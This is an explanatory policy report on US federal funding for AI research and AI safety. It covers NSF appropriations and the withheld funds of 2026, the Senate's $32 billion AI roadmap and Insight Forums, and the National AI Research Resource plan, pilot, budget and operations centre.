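In its report, the Senate committee told NSF to spend at least as much on AI as Congress had provided in FY2024. The committee also supported research on the "transparency, interpretability, and explainability of AI". Interpretability is a branch of safety research, so this comes close to endorsing part of what the scientists wanted, but the committee attached no sum to it. COSSA notes that instructions in the House and Senate reports carried over to the final agreement unless that agreement said otherwise. NSF therefore had a minimum for AI spending as a whole, though it was not legally binding.

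### FY2027

The President tried again to cut NSF's budget the following spring. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), dated 3 April, sought roughly $3.96 billion, a cut of 55 percent. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, the request would have abolished the directorate for the social sciences and concentrated the smaller budget on AI, quantum research and the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to use AI for scientific discovery.

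The House Appropriations Committee proposed $7 billion for NSF, the same amount it had proposed the year before. In mid-November 2026 the Senate released a bill with about $8.83 billion, slightly more than NSF's FY2026 budget. The House version leaves NSF considerable discretion and doesn't mention the social sciences directorate. The Senate version rejects abolishing that directorate, states that the administration ignored earlier limits on cuts to directorates, and requires NSF to publish its calls for proposals on time.

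On 19 November 2026, the House and Senate were still negotiating, and a continuing resolution was funding the government until 11 December. The previous year's talks began from similar positions and ended much nearer the Senate's figure, which is a weak reason to expect the same again.

Even the Senate's figure would be only 47 percent of the authorized amount, the lowest share of the five years. If it became law, NSF's appropriations over those years would total about $45.6 billion, including FY2023 supplemental funding, compared with $44.2 billion for five years at the FY2022 level. NSF would have received about $1.4 billion, or 4 percent, of the $37 billion increase that Congress authorized, before adjusting for inflation.

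### Money that Congress appropriated and NSF did not spend

These totals still overstate what reached researchers, because the administration cancelled or held back some of the money after Congress had approved it.

The first cut was to the $234 million in emergency construction funds, which President Trump cancelled nine days after he signed the FY2025 spending law on 15 March 2025. In the FY2026 request, most of the construction account was for a supercomputing centre at the University of Texas, and the rest included new infrastructure in Antarctica. Without the $234 million, NSF had $8.83 billion available in FY2025, so its FY2026 budget was about 1 percent lower than the year before. If the cancelled funds are counted, the decrease was 3.4 percent.

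A much larger sum was at stake in 2026. On 2 October, two days after the fiscal year ended, the New York Times reported that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion over the year. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes the newspaper's estimate that this was about one fifth of the main research budget. The first signs had come from inside the agency. Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets* describes cuts of up to 30 percent to individual programs and $200 million to the biology directorate. A memo told staff not to tell grant holders about the changes. By early September, NSF had issued over 40 percent fewer research grants than in recent years (Zhang 2026, *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*). Later that month, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn 2026) put the agency more than a billion dollars behind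 on grants.

Reports differ on where the money was meant to go. Unnamed sources told the journal *Science*, whose account Eos repeats, that they suspected it was for X-Labs. NSF announced this $1.5 billion program in May 2026 to fund independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs outside academic and industrial laboratories. *Nature*, as Zhang summarizes it, reported that the White House was withholding $1 billion for a project called Grand Research Challenges. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was leading that project, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Whitesides Demand Transparency on OSTP Initiative Funded with NSF Money* (2026). At a hearing on 22 July, Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, asked OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, what had happened to nearly $1 billion from NSF's directorates. He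 said he was not familiar with the details and referred her to NSF. Two days later *Nature* reported that $300 million had come from the directorate for mathematics and the physical sciences alone.

### NSF's explanations

NSF gave more than one explanation. In September its spokesperson, Michael England, told Physics Today for *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026) that the previous autumn's shutdown had affected the timing of awards. He also said that NSF was making longer and larger awards, which meant less paperwork for researchers. According to UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*, which relays coverage by The Hill, a Washington newspaper, England told the New York Times after its report that NSF had moved the funds to invest in its own priorities, which matched the administration's broader initiatives.

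The last explanation fits the evidence best. A shutdown could delay grants, but it would not lead an agency to cut program budgets by 30 percent or, as *Nature* reported, to plan for 46 percent fewer grants over the whole year. Larger awards would explain the fall in the number of grants, but not the $1.4 billion left unspent. In physics, where the number of grants fell least, the president of the American Astronomical Society pointed out that total funding had fallen further than the number of grants, which means the average award shrank. Republicans on the House Science Committee offered some support for NSF in June, saying that its total spending was "very commensurate" with previous years, but more than three months of the fiscal year remained and later figures suggest otherwise.

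The White House budget office could slow NSF's spending. An agency cannot commit its appropriation until that office releases the money, a step called apportionment, and the office can attach conditions. OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities*, a public copy of the apportionment documents for NSF's main research account, includes a condition that NSF could use the money it covered only for salaries and legally required payments until it submitted a spending plan. This shows that the White House controlled the timing, but not that it ordered NSF to hold back the $1.4 billion.

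The withheld money is not yet lost, because NSF has two years to commit its research appropriation and can use FY2026 money until 30 September 2027. According to a later OpenOMB document, an estimated $1.7 billion from the account carried over into the new fiscal year. Some of this may be a normal year-end balance, but Kei Koizumi of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Physics Today that NSF had traditionally committed its money within the first year.

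Lofgren believes that NSF's actions may violate Congress's power over spending. NSF can answer that it still intends to spend the money within the two-year limit, and that Congress appropriated it for research in general. Widder finds that all six older research directorates lost more than the 5 percent Congress had allowed, with the social sciences down 40 percent and biology 27 percent, but the 5 percent limit was not legally binding. The clearest violation would come if the money expired unspent in 2027. If NSF instead spends it on X-Labs, it will have used the full appropriation, but university scientists will have lost much of the money they expected.

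### What happened to AI grants

The available figures don't show how many AI grants NSF cut or delayed. The computer science directorate, a likely funder of university AI research, was one of the six whose budgets fell by more than the 5 percent limit. It had $989 million in FY2024, so it lost at least $49 million. The cut probably hurt some of its AI projects, including any safety projects that would have been next in line for a grant.

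AI as a whole may have gained from the same decisions. Two sources told The New York Times that the administration wanted to direct the withheld money to other priorities, including AI and quantum computing. NSF has announced that X-Labs is inviting proposals on AI for physical systems. The President's FY2026 request would have raised AI spending by 3.1 percent while cutting the computer science directorate by 65 percent. With a budget like that, an agency could truthfully tell Congress that it was spending more on AI, even if the program that usually funds research on why language models deceive their users had run out of money.

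The reports on X-Labs and the Grand Research Challenges do not describe preventing serious harm from AI as a purpose of either program. Until NSF publishes awards for that purpose, none of the redirected money counts as AI safety funding. The reports also give no sign that NSF singled out safety grants for cuts. The agency seems to have treated them like its other ordinary research grants, at a time when it was issuing far fewer of those. Its plans for FY2027 suggest that the decline may continue. In the calls for proposals it released in August 2026, NSF expected to award at least 30 percent fewer grants in mathematics, chemistry, astronomy and materials research than in the past, though it noted that the estimates depended on what Congress appropriated.

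## The Senate proposal for $32 billion a year

On 15 May 2024 four senators proposed that the federal government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, about three and a half times NSF's budget for that year. They took the figure from a national security commission that had finished its work before ChatGPT was released. Two of the senators, Chuck Schumer and Todd Young, had written the Endless Frontier Act. The others were Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota.

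### Where the figure came from

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission published its 750-page final report in March 2021. Peterson (2021) reports in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* that the commission wanted $40 billion a year, including $8 billion for AI research at the Defense Department.

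The commission reached the other $32 billion by repeated doubling. It estimated that civilian agencies had spent about $1 billion on AI research in FY2020. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* proposes $2 billion for FY2022, doubling each year to reach $32 billion in FY2026. The table also lists amounts for a few AI programs at NSF and the Energy Department, such as new research institutes and awards for leading scientists, but these total no more than about $600 million in any year. A proposed new agency, the National Technology Foundation, would have spent part of the rest on AI and seven other technologies. The commission described all its figures as "initial estimates".

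NSCAI argued for the increase on competitive grounds in *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), a chapter of its final report. The commission warned that professors and graduate students were leaving universities for industry. It also thought companies were concentrating too heavily on machine learning while China's government directed its own AI effort. NSCAI noted that spending $32 billion a year would bring AI funding close to that of biomedical research, for which the National Institutes of Health had a budget of $41 billion in 2020.

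The commission listed eleven priority research areas. Three overlap with safety research: testing AI systems, making them robust and assessing their risks. The testing item includes better ways to predict and control a system's behaviour, so that several systems working together do not cause "unexpected negative outcomes". But the list also includes progress toward "more general AI" and systems that act with little supervision, the kind of work that worried Bengio and Russell. Because the commission did not divide the $32 billion among the eleven areas, the amount it meant for safety is unknown. It did give separate figures for two testing projects, $25 million for NIST's AI testbeds and $1.2 million for independent centres to test national security systems.

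### The AI Insight Forums

Schumer revived the figure in autumn 2023, during the AI Insight Forums. He had announced these meetings in June, arguing that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a technology changing so quickly. The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, held and moderated nine forums between 13 September and 6 December. They said more than 150 experts took part. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended the first. The meetings were private, but Schumer's office published participants' written statements.

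The second forum, on 24 October, was about innovation. Schumer told reporters afterwards that participants had said "at a minimum $32 billion" was needed for government projects such as the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Axios, which reported the remark, did not say whether he meant $32 billion a year, but the sum matches the commission's target for FY2026. One participant, Ylli Bajraktari, ran the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organization that Schmidt chaired, so he may have introduced the figure. Schumer found almost universal support for more money, "even among some very conservative people".

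The money was for research on data and modelling, for education and for shared computing. Max Tegmark, who was also there, tried to turn the discussion to artificial general intelligence. He told Axios that nobody wanted to discuss it and that one participant had called him out by name for bringing it up. Schumer confirmed that the participants were divided and said that some were not worried, but that "we can't take" a danger that severe.

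The eighth forum, on 6 December, was officially about the dangers of AI. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, reports that Schumer began by giving each of the seventeen participants thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their probabilities of a disastrous and a good outcome from AGI. Several said their p(doom) was zero. Russell, who attended, complained that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Hodan Omaar, of a technology policy think tank, had no such interest but was also sceptical, and compared the risk from AGI to other hypothetical dangers that nobody had shown to be real.

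In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum* (2023), Schumer said he thought everyone could agree that alignment research was "key to decreasing existential risk" and that the federal government had a role in making sure it happened quickly. This endorsement was close to what Bengio and Russell had asked for in July. But Schumer did not name a sum, and Miller's list of the issues discussed that morning does not include research funding.

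The ninth forum, on national security, took place the same day, and Miller's list for it does include funding. Schumer concluded in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks Ninth AI Insight Forum* (2023) that the country needed "robust investments to grow the defense AI industry". When people from technology companies urged the government to make "big bets on AI", Matthew Biggs, the president of an engineers' union, replied that they were talking about billions of taxpayers' dollars, which needed strict oversight.

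### The roadmap's funding list

The four senators published their conclusions five months later as a 31-page roadmap for Senate committees. They asked the Appropriations Committee to reach $32 billion a year "as soon as possible" and named twelve priorities for the extra money. The table shows which priorities count as safety research, judged by their stated purpose.

| Priority | What it would mainly pay for | Safety research? |
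|---|---|---|
| Research across many agencies, including "AI-ready data" and trustworthy AI | General AI research and AI for other sciences | Not as worded |
| CHIPS and Science Act programs that Congress had not fully funded | Technology development, computing, microelectronics and education | No |
| Design and manufacture of advanced AI chips | Hardware research | No |
| NAIRR and the National AI Research Institutes | Computing access, and research of several kinds | Only where safety projects benefit |
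| "AI Grand Challenge" competitions | AI for science, engineering and medicine; secure and efficient software and hardware | Not as worded |
| AI work at NIST, including the AI Safety Institute, and repairs to NIST's buildings | Testing and evaluation; construction | In part |
| Staff and computers for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls | Administration | No |
| AI combined with robotics | General AI research | No |
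| A testbed for discovering new materials | AI for other sciences | No |
| AI readiness and cybersecurity in local elections | Grants to election offices | No |
| Modernizing federal services | Government use of AI | No |
| AI in critical infrastructure, smart cities and transport | Research on uses of AI | Not as worded |

The first item is the hardest to classify. Its "foundational trustworthy AI topics" are transparency, explainability, privacy, interoperability and security. The blogger thezvi, in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, read this as support for AI safety in a broad sense and was pleased to find it so near the top. The senators' wording would have allowed an agency to use the money to study why models deceive people, but also to spend all of it on privacy or on getting different companies' software to work together.

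Of the items in the proposal, the one for NIST most plausibly counts as safety funding. Fortune (2024) said the proposed spending would include new testing standards "to try and understand the potential harms of the technology", which fits the definition of safety research. However, the senators put the AI Safety Institute in the same item as years of overdue building repairs.

A separate list of twelve defence priorities contains clearer examples. One is money for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, to build testbeds and tools for evaluating AI models. Another is work to assess and reduce the danger that AI will help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A third is funding for better AI-assisted chemical and biological synthesis and for safeguards against its misuse. Most of the other items are military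 uses of AI, such as logistics, battlefield command and weapons. None of this was part of the $32 billion. The senators gave no figure for defence in the roadmap, but Schumer told reporters the defence sum would probably be about as large as the civilian one, according to AIP's *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*.

The senators did not reserve any money for safety, or for any other item on either list. Even 1 percent of the $32 billion would have been $320 million a year, 32 times the $10 million that the AI Safety Institute was receiving. Alignment, which Schumer had called key in December, does not appear in the funding list. The nearest equivalent comes about ten pages later, in a section on risks, where the senators encouraged committees to write legislation supporting research on the dangers of AI systems' capabilities. That passage fairly summarized what the scientists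 wanted, but it did not specify an amount, an agency or a deadline.

### Too little safety, or too much money

The roadmap arguably favoured innovation over safeguards. Thezvi pointed out that existential risk took up at most part of two of the nine forums, while AI's benefits and its more ordinary harms had three full forums each. The text is similarly unbalanced, since the senators gave the Appropriations Committee a target for innovation funding and a list of programs to fund, but on risk they mostly encouraged companies to test their products and asked committees to "explore", "investigate" or "consider" possible rules.

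Schumer answered that the roadmap would "supplement, not supplant" the work of the committees, which would have to settle the specifics. That is a reasonable defence of its vagueness about regulation, since the committees would have to write any new law. It is a weaker defence of the funding list, because the senators told the appropriators how much to spend on AI as a whole and could also have suggested a minimum for safety.

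Thezvi also criticized the senators for not saying how much money each item would get. He suspected that they had taken the commission's total and attached a "laundry list" to it, and he thought semiconductors could easily absorb most of the money. He did not oppose the spending as a whole. He noted that the senators had no plan to pay for it, but he expected economic growth to cover the cost. He also considered NIST's AI work badly underfunded. His main doubt was about funding research that companies already had good reasons to do themselves.

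*Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a reply to that doubt. It argues that companies tend to spend too little on research whose benefits spread beyond the firm that pays for it, such as work on interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy. The argument is much stronger for safety research than for AI chips or robots, which companies can sell. The senators could have answered thezvi more easily if they had reserved part of the $32 billion for research that companies underfund.

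Schumer's only comments on the cost were that it was a genuine emergency expense and that "we're going to figure out the best way to get it done".

### The emergency appropriation

The senators needed emergency money because Congress had capped total spending for FY2024 and FY2025. Agencies were spending about $3 billion a year on non-defence AI research, so reaching $32 billion would take another $29 billion, more than three times NSF's budget. Under the caps, the Appropriations Committees would have had to take that money from other programs. An emergency appropriation would avoid this, and Schumer had already helped secure one for the semiconductor industry in the CHIPS and Science Act.

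The Appropriations Committee still had to draft the text of the plan, the Republican House had to agree to it, and the President had to accept that AI research was an emergency. Schumer said he would raise the subject with House Speaker Mike Johnson. The senators also wanted to move much faster than the commission, which had given agencies five years to grow. An agency that receives ten times as much money all at once needs many more staff to review proposals, and universities need time to hire people who can do the research.

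Congress never passed the emergency appropriation. In October 2024 its leaders were considering a year-end AI package that would have supported research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Year-End AI Bill Gains Momentum as Challenges in Congress Loom* (2024). Republicans then won the Senate in November and had little reason to make a deal before they took control. A week after the election, Axios (2024) reported that the larger ambitions for AI legislation were "all but dead".

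The stopgap spending bill that congressional leaders released on 17 December did include a few AI measures. The ones that Axios (2024) described dealt with deepfakes and American investment in Chinese technology, not research funding. Even these were dropped within the week. President-elect Trump complained that the 1,547-page bill was full of "giveaways" to Democrats, and House Republicans abandoned it, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. On 21 December Congress passed a version without many of the technology provisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech, Broadband Bills Dropped by Congress in New Funding Bill* (2025).

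The full-year law for FY2025, which followed in March, included emergency money for NSF, but this was the $234 million for construction that Trump later cancelled. For FY2026, Congress supported AI research through ordinary appropriations, on a far smaller scale. NIST, for example, received up to $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to the advocacy group ARI.

The next table compares the commission's targets with federal spending. The FY2022 figure and the FY2024 request come from NITRD, the interagency program that compiles federal computing research budgets. The FY2023 figure is from AIP and the FY2025 figure from CSIS.

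| Fiscal year | Commission's target ($ billion) | Federal AI research ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 2023 | 4 | about 3 |
| 2024 | 8 | 3.1 (requested) |
| 2025 | 16 | about 3.3 |
| 2026 | 32 | No total available |

The government appears to have exceeded the first target, but the federal totals include projects in which AI is only one element. In FY2023 about $1.8 billion went to projects with AI at their core, less than half of the commission's target for that year. The targets then kept doubling while spending barely grew, and by FY2025 the government was spending about a fifth of what the commission had recommended. Part of the FY2024 shortfall came from President Biden's request, which was less than half of that year's target.

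The missing total for FY2026 could not have come close to $32 billion. NSF and NIST together received $10.6 billion that year for all their work. Even if they had spent all of it on AI, they would have supplied only about a third of the proposed amount.

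## The National AI Research Resource: the plan, the pilot and its money

In their 2024 roadmap, the senators asked for money for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF had opened as a pilot that January to give researchers computing power, data and software that few universities can afford. A year earlier, a task force had told Congress that a full version would cost about $440 million a year. Congress provided $30 million for FY2026.

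### Which safety research needs a supercomputer

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) gives rough published estimates of the cost of training a language model: $50,000 for one with 110 million parameters, $200,000 for 340 million and $1.6 million for 1.5 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters.

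Suppose a university group has a training method meant to stop models from deceiving their users, and wants to know whether it keeps working as models grow. The group trains two models at each of the three smaller sizes, one with the method and one without. At those prices the six models would cost $3.7 million, and the largest would still be less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Chips have become more efficient since then, but companies' models have also grown.

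Much safety research requires only running models that someone else has trained. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a model. A single GPU may be enough if the model is small and its developer has published the parameters, but a large model needs many GPUs working together. Researchers who try to trick a model into misbehaving may have to run it hundreds of thousands of times. Tests of dangerous capabilities can also take a lot of computing because the model may work for hours on each attempt. If a company keeps a model's parameters secret, researchers need access to the company's own service, and extra processors at a university don't help.

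Some safety research needs hardly any computing. Russell's work on assistance games is still largely mathematics, and a study of how governments should respond to a rogue AI mainly needs people. NAIRR does little for such projects because it supplies computing time, not salaries. Under the task force's plan, even applicants for large amounts of computing would have to say who was funding the rest of their project.

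### The task force's plan

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to set up a task force to judge whether a shared resource was feasible and worthwhile, and to work out how to build it. The task force had twelve members, four each from universities, government and private organizations. They included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Andrew Moore of Google Cloud and Elham Tabassi of NIST. The task force started work in mid-2021 and delivered its final report in January 2023.

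The task force proposed a single website through which researchers could reach many supercomputers, commercial cloud services and data collections, each run by a different supplier. Most members chose NSF as the lead agency. NSF would pay an independent organization to run the website, train users and allocate computing time, while a committee of senior officials from several agencies set the strategy. Those agencies would pay the suppliers from their own budgets.

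Researchers would get computing time either through credits from an agency, for example along with a research grant, or by applying to the operating organization. Its staff would decide within two weeks on small requests, worth about $1,000 and suitable for a class of students. Panels of outside scientists would review larger requests every quarter. Academics would have priority, but non-profit organizations, government laboratories and small companies with certain federal grants could also apply. The director could give out 5 to 10 percent of the resources at their discretion, mainly for emergencies such as a pandemic.

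Most of the cost would be for the suppliers.

| Component | First year | Each later year | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, data, software and training | $375 million | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating organization | $70 million | $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | $450 million | $440 million | $2.65 billion |

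The task force rounded the total to $2.6 billion. Because AI hardware ages quickly, it recommended choosing a new group of at least six suppliers every two years, at $750 million per group. Each supplier would serve for up to six years. After the start-up period, a third of the equipment would therefore always be new, and researchers could keep using the rest while they moved their projects to the new machines.

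### What the plan did for safety

The task force gave NAIRR four goals: innovation, a more diverse group of researchers, greater capacity and trustworthy AI. It named AI safety, testing and auditing among the fields that would benefit from wider access. It also wanted researchers to have testbeds, which are controlled environments for trying out AI systems, and an archive of datasets that NAIRR had withdrawn, so they could study how biased data affects models and how robust models are to it.

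Most of the safeguards dealt with privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The operating organization would check proposals and datasets for threats to them, with help from an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people. Every user would have to take yearly training. The board would also advise on "AI risks and blind spots", a phrase broad enough to include dangerous capabilities, but the criteria for judging proposals covered only privacy and rights. A project to make an AI system better at finding weaknesses in power-grid software could easily pass that check, since it need not use personal data or discriminate against anyone.

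The task force did not give safety research its own budget line. Its rules for sharing out computing time varied by size of request and by agency, but not by subject. Trustworthy AI was a goal of the plan, but had no guaranteed share of the $2.6 billion. The 2024 roadmap treated safety in much the same way.

### The pilot

The task force had suggested a stopgap pilot in which NSF would pay existing computing centres to take on more AI researchers. The pilot would wind down once the full system was working, in its second year. NSF opened the pilot with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells services to grant applicants, describes the pilot as "stitched-together" from federal supercomputers, companies' cloud credits, datasets and pre-trained models. The pilot was meant to last two years,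 but in September 2026 it was in its third and the full system did not yet exist.

The number of users has grown quickly. CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reported more than 400 research teams in September 2025, when NSF invited bids to run a permanent centre. A year later NSF counted more than 800 projects, as well as thousands of "innovators and students". The two figures aren't quite comparable, because one team can have several projects. Both are much smaller than the 150,000 users the task force had in mind for the finished system.

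NSF's count covers successful projects but not applications, so it doesn't show how hard it is to get accepted. It also doesn't separate federal computing from donated computing, or safety projects from the rest. CPS-VO mentions results in agriculture, drug discovery, cybersecurity and education. The agriculture, drug discovery and education projects use AI in other fields. The cybersecurity work might include protecting AI systems from attack, or it might simply use AI to protect ordinary computers. On this evidence, none of the pilot's budget counts as safety funding if judged by its stated purpose, although some of the 800 projects may well be about safety.

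Donated computing has let the pilot serve more people than its budget could pay for, but the donations depend on what Granted calls the "goodwill" of the suppliers. A company can stop donating when paying customers want the same chips. Safety researchers also face a conflict of interest, because a group that wants to publish an embarrassing test of a company's model may not want to depend on that company for computing time. Federal machines avoid this problem, so the mix of federal and donated computing matters more to safety researchers than to chemists.

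### What Congress provided

For FY2026, the House committee proposed $25 million for the pilot, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025), and the Senate committee proposed $30 million, according to the Council's *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The final agreement contained the Senate's figure, as Federal Budget IQ also reported. That figure is in the explanatory statement, so it does not legally bind NSF.

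The sum is about 7 percent of the $440 million that the task force wanted for an ordinary year. This is a fair comparison of new money for NAIRR, because the task force also planned to use existing machines and its estimate was mainly for additional ones. It does not cover all the federal computing that AI researchers use, and it probably understates the government's contribution, because other parts of the budget pay for the federal supercomputers that the pilot borrows.

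For FY2027 the House committee again urged NSF to give priority to AI and quantum computing, and again encouraged it to support research on AI's implications for society. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) describes the committee's report as "replete with guidance" on AI but lists no sum for NAIRR. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its bills until 12 November, and the $30 million for FY2026 remained the latest amount Congress had approved.

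House appropriators also wanted NSF to fold its education budget into its research account, which would get $6.4 billion, 10 percent less than in FY2026. Even if NAIRR kept its $30 million, it would share a smaller account with more programs.

### What $30 million buys

By the task force's figures, NAIRR at full capacity would provide 140 to 180 million hours a year on computers with four GPUs each, enough for 150,000 people to use one for about 1,000 hours. Its suppliers would cost $375 million a year, which works out to $2.08 to $2.68 per hour for each computer, or 52 to 67 cents per hour for each GPU.

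At that price, $30 million buys 45 to 58 million GPU-hours, about as much as 5,100 to 6,600 GPUs provide running nonstop for a year. That would give 11,000 to 14,000 researchers the 1,000 hours each on a four-GPU computer that the task force had planned. The task force calculated that NAIRR could support 75,000 ordinary users and 120 teams working on problems the size of GPT-3. Each of those teams would need about 625,000 hours on a four-GPU computer, so $30 million could instead support 18 to 23 such teams and no other users.

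These results are rough. The $375 million was also meant for data, software and training, so the implied price of computing is too high. But the task force may have been optimistic about how many people the money would serve. It had based its budget on one agency's computing from FY2016 to FY2021, when meeting the needs of about 19,000 users would have cost more than $1 billion. At that rate, $2.25 billion over six years would serve about 42,000 people rather than 150,000. Cheaper computing or lighter use by students might explain much of the difference.

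If a GPU hour instead cost $2, a round figure chosen only for comparison, $30 million would buy 15 million hours, enough for six teams working at the scale of GPT-3. The calculation also assumes that NSF spends the whole sum on processors, when it has to pay for staff, user support and storage too.

Either way, the money is enough for many experiments on small and medium-sized models but not for building a leading one. Bengio estimated that a single large model would cost about $100 million. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, Ellen Zegura, the acting head of NSF's computer science directorate, said there would be computing "at the very highest end that NSF will be priced out of". She wanted researchers to have access to the next level down, and said they had to stay "in shooting distance" of the top so that a tested idea could move on to larger systems.

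Her approach suits some safety research better than other kinds. Researchers can develop a way of reading a model's internal workings on a small model and try it on a bigger one later. A dangerous ability that appears only in the largest models is harder to study, because researchers can't start with a smaller model. They would need access to a company's model, which $30 million of processors would not give them.

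### From pilot to operations centre

In September 2025, NSF began seeking an operator for a lasting version of NAIRR through a call for proposals titled *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The call cited a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The project had thus kept White House support under a new president, even though the 2023 plan for NAIRR heavily emphasized diversity and drew on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

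FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* reported that Congress had not authorized a full-scale NAIRR, although both parties supported the idea. NSF could go ahead because its general mandate already covers such projects. A year later, MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reported that senators had reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR formally.

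On 1 September 2026 NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to lead the work, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Both had links to the original plan. Dan Stanzione, the Texas centre's director, served on the task force. Frank Würthwein, who will direct the new operations centre, briefed it in 2021 as San Diego's interim director. Few American universities run computers on a national scale, so some overlap was likely.

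The operations centre will manage the website, connect the suppliers' systems, train users and take over suitable tasks from the pilot. According to Granted, the award is $35 million over five years, the maximum in NSF's call. That is $7 million a year, compared with the $60 million a year that the task force thought the operating organization would need. NSF had asked for a "lean" centre, and a smaller NAIRR needs less management. The award covers only the running of the resource, so NSF still has to obtain the computers.

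NSF is relying partly on others to pay for computing. In 2026 it announced a $100 million program to set up as many as ten regional AI hubs. States, universities, companies and charities will contribute the computing, while NSF pays for coordination, staff training and teaching materials. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that regional partners could together obtain more computing than any federal program could alone. This is a large change from the task force's plan, which would have made the federal government NAIRR's main sponsor. It may provide more computing than $30 million a year would, but the partners will help decide who uses it, and a state that pays for a hub to help its farmers has little reason to give computing time to alignment research.

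NSF has also awarded $83 million for data systems that will work with NAIRR. Together, the FY2026 appropriation and the full value of the operations centre, the hubs and the data awards come to $248 million, less than a tenth of the task force's six-year budget. The total may include some money twice if NSF pays for the centre from NAIRR's appropriation.

In its announcement, NSF presented the new centre as a contribution to scientific discovery and American leadership. It did not mention safety or trustworthy AI, though the task force had made trustworthy AI one of NAIRR's four goals. Safety researchers can still apply for computing time, but they now have less reason to expect that the people running NAIRR will see their work as part of its purpose.

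### Does more computing make AI safer?

Someone worried about AI could object that a resource open to everyone may speed up the development of more capable systems as much as it helps safety research. The 2023 plan gives some grounds for this. The task force listed innovation first among its goals, and it preferred that the system include, from the start, a machine able to train models with a trillion parameters. If most users are trying to make AI more powerful, a safety researcher who gains 1,000 hours of computing may still fall further behind the systems they are trying to understand.

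A supporter of NAIRR can reply that universities have little effect on the pace of AI development. The nearly $700 billion that Sanders cited for four companies' data centres is more than 20,000 times NAIRR's $30 million. Those companies will keep building more capable systems whether or not a few hundred academics get more computing. They also tend to underfund research that benefits everyone, as CSIS argued, and have little reason to pay for independent tests of their own products. An extra hour of computing at a university may therefore add proportionally more to safety than to capabilities.

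One weakness of the reply is that ideas are easier to share than processors. A student might use a few hundred dollars' worth of computing to find a more efficient way to train models, which a company could then apply across its data centres. Safety methods can spread in the same way, but a company gains more from a method that cuts its costs than from one that makes its product slower or more cautious.

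The strength of this objection depends largely on who the users are. A biologist who uses an existing model to search for new drugs does little to make AI more powerful. If most of the pilot's projects are like that, the objection is much weaker, but so is the case for calling NAIRR a safety program.

NSF could improve the balance without building separate computers for safety. Under the task force's plan, agencies could attach computing credits to their own research grants, so NSF could give credits to researchers in its safety programs. It could also reserve some of the computing time that applicants compete for for safety research, as the task force proposed to do for emergencies. At full scale, the director's 5 to 10 percent would have been worth $19 million to $38 million a year, about as much as Congress gave all of NAIRR in FY2026. The same share of $30 million is $1.5 million to $3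 million, or 2 to 6 million GPU-hours at the task force's implied price. That is too little to train a leading model, but it could support a good deal of interpretability research on existing models.

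## The CREATE AI Act

The CREATE AI Act (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act) would establish NAIRR permanently in law. NSF could reserve some of NAIRR's computing time for safety research on its own initiative, but a House version of the bill from March 2025 would have required something close to this. The requirement was gone by the time the House Science Committee approved the bill in June 2026. None of the versions from 2025 and 2026 authorizes any money.

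### Two committees and no floor vote

Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker introduced the first version, S. 2714, on 27 July 2023. The first three wrote the $32 billion roadmap with Schumer the following year. Representatives Anna Eshoo, a Democrat, and Michael McCaul, a Republican, led an identical House bill, which attracted 56 Democratic and 12 Republican co-sponsors, according to AIP's *CREATE AI Act*. The sponsors' summary, Heinrich's *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, describes NAIRR as a cloud computing service with free or low-cost access to processors and datasets, which would also serve as a testbed for trustworthy AI practices.

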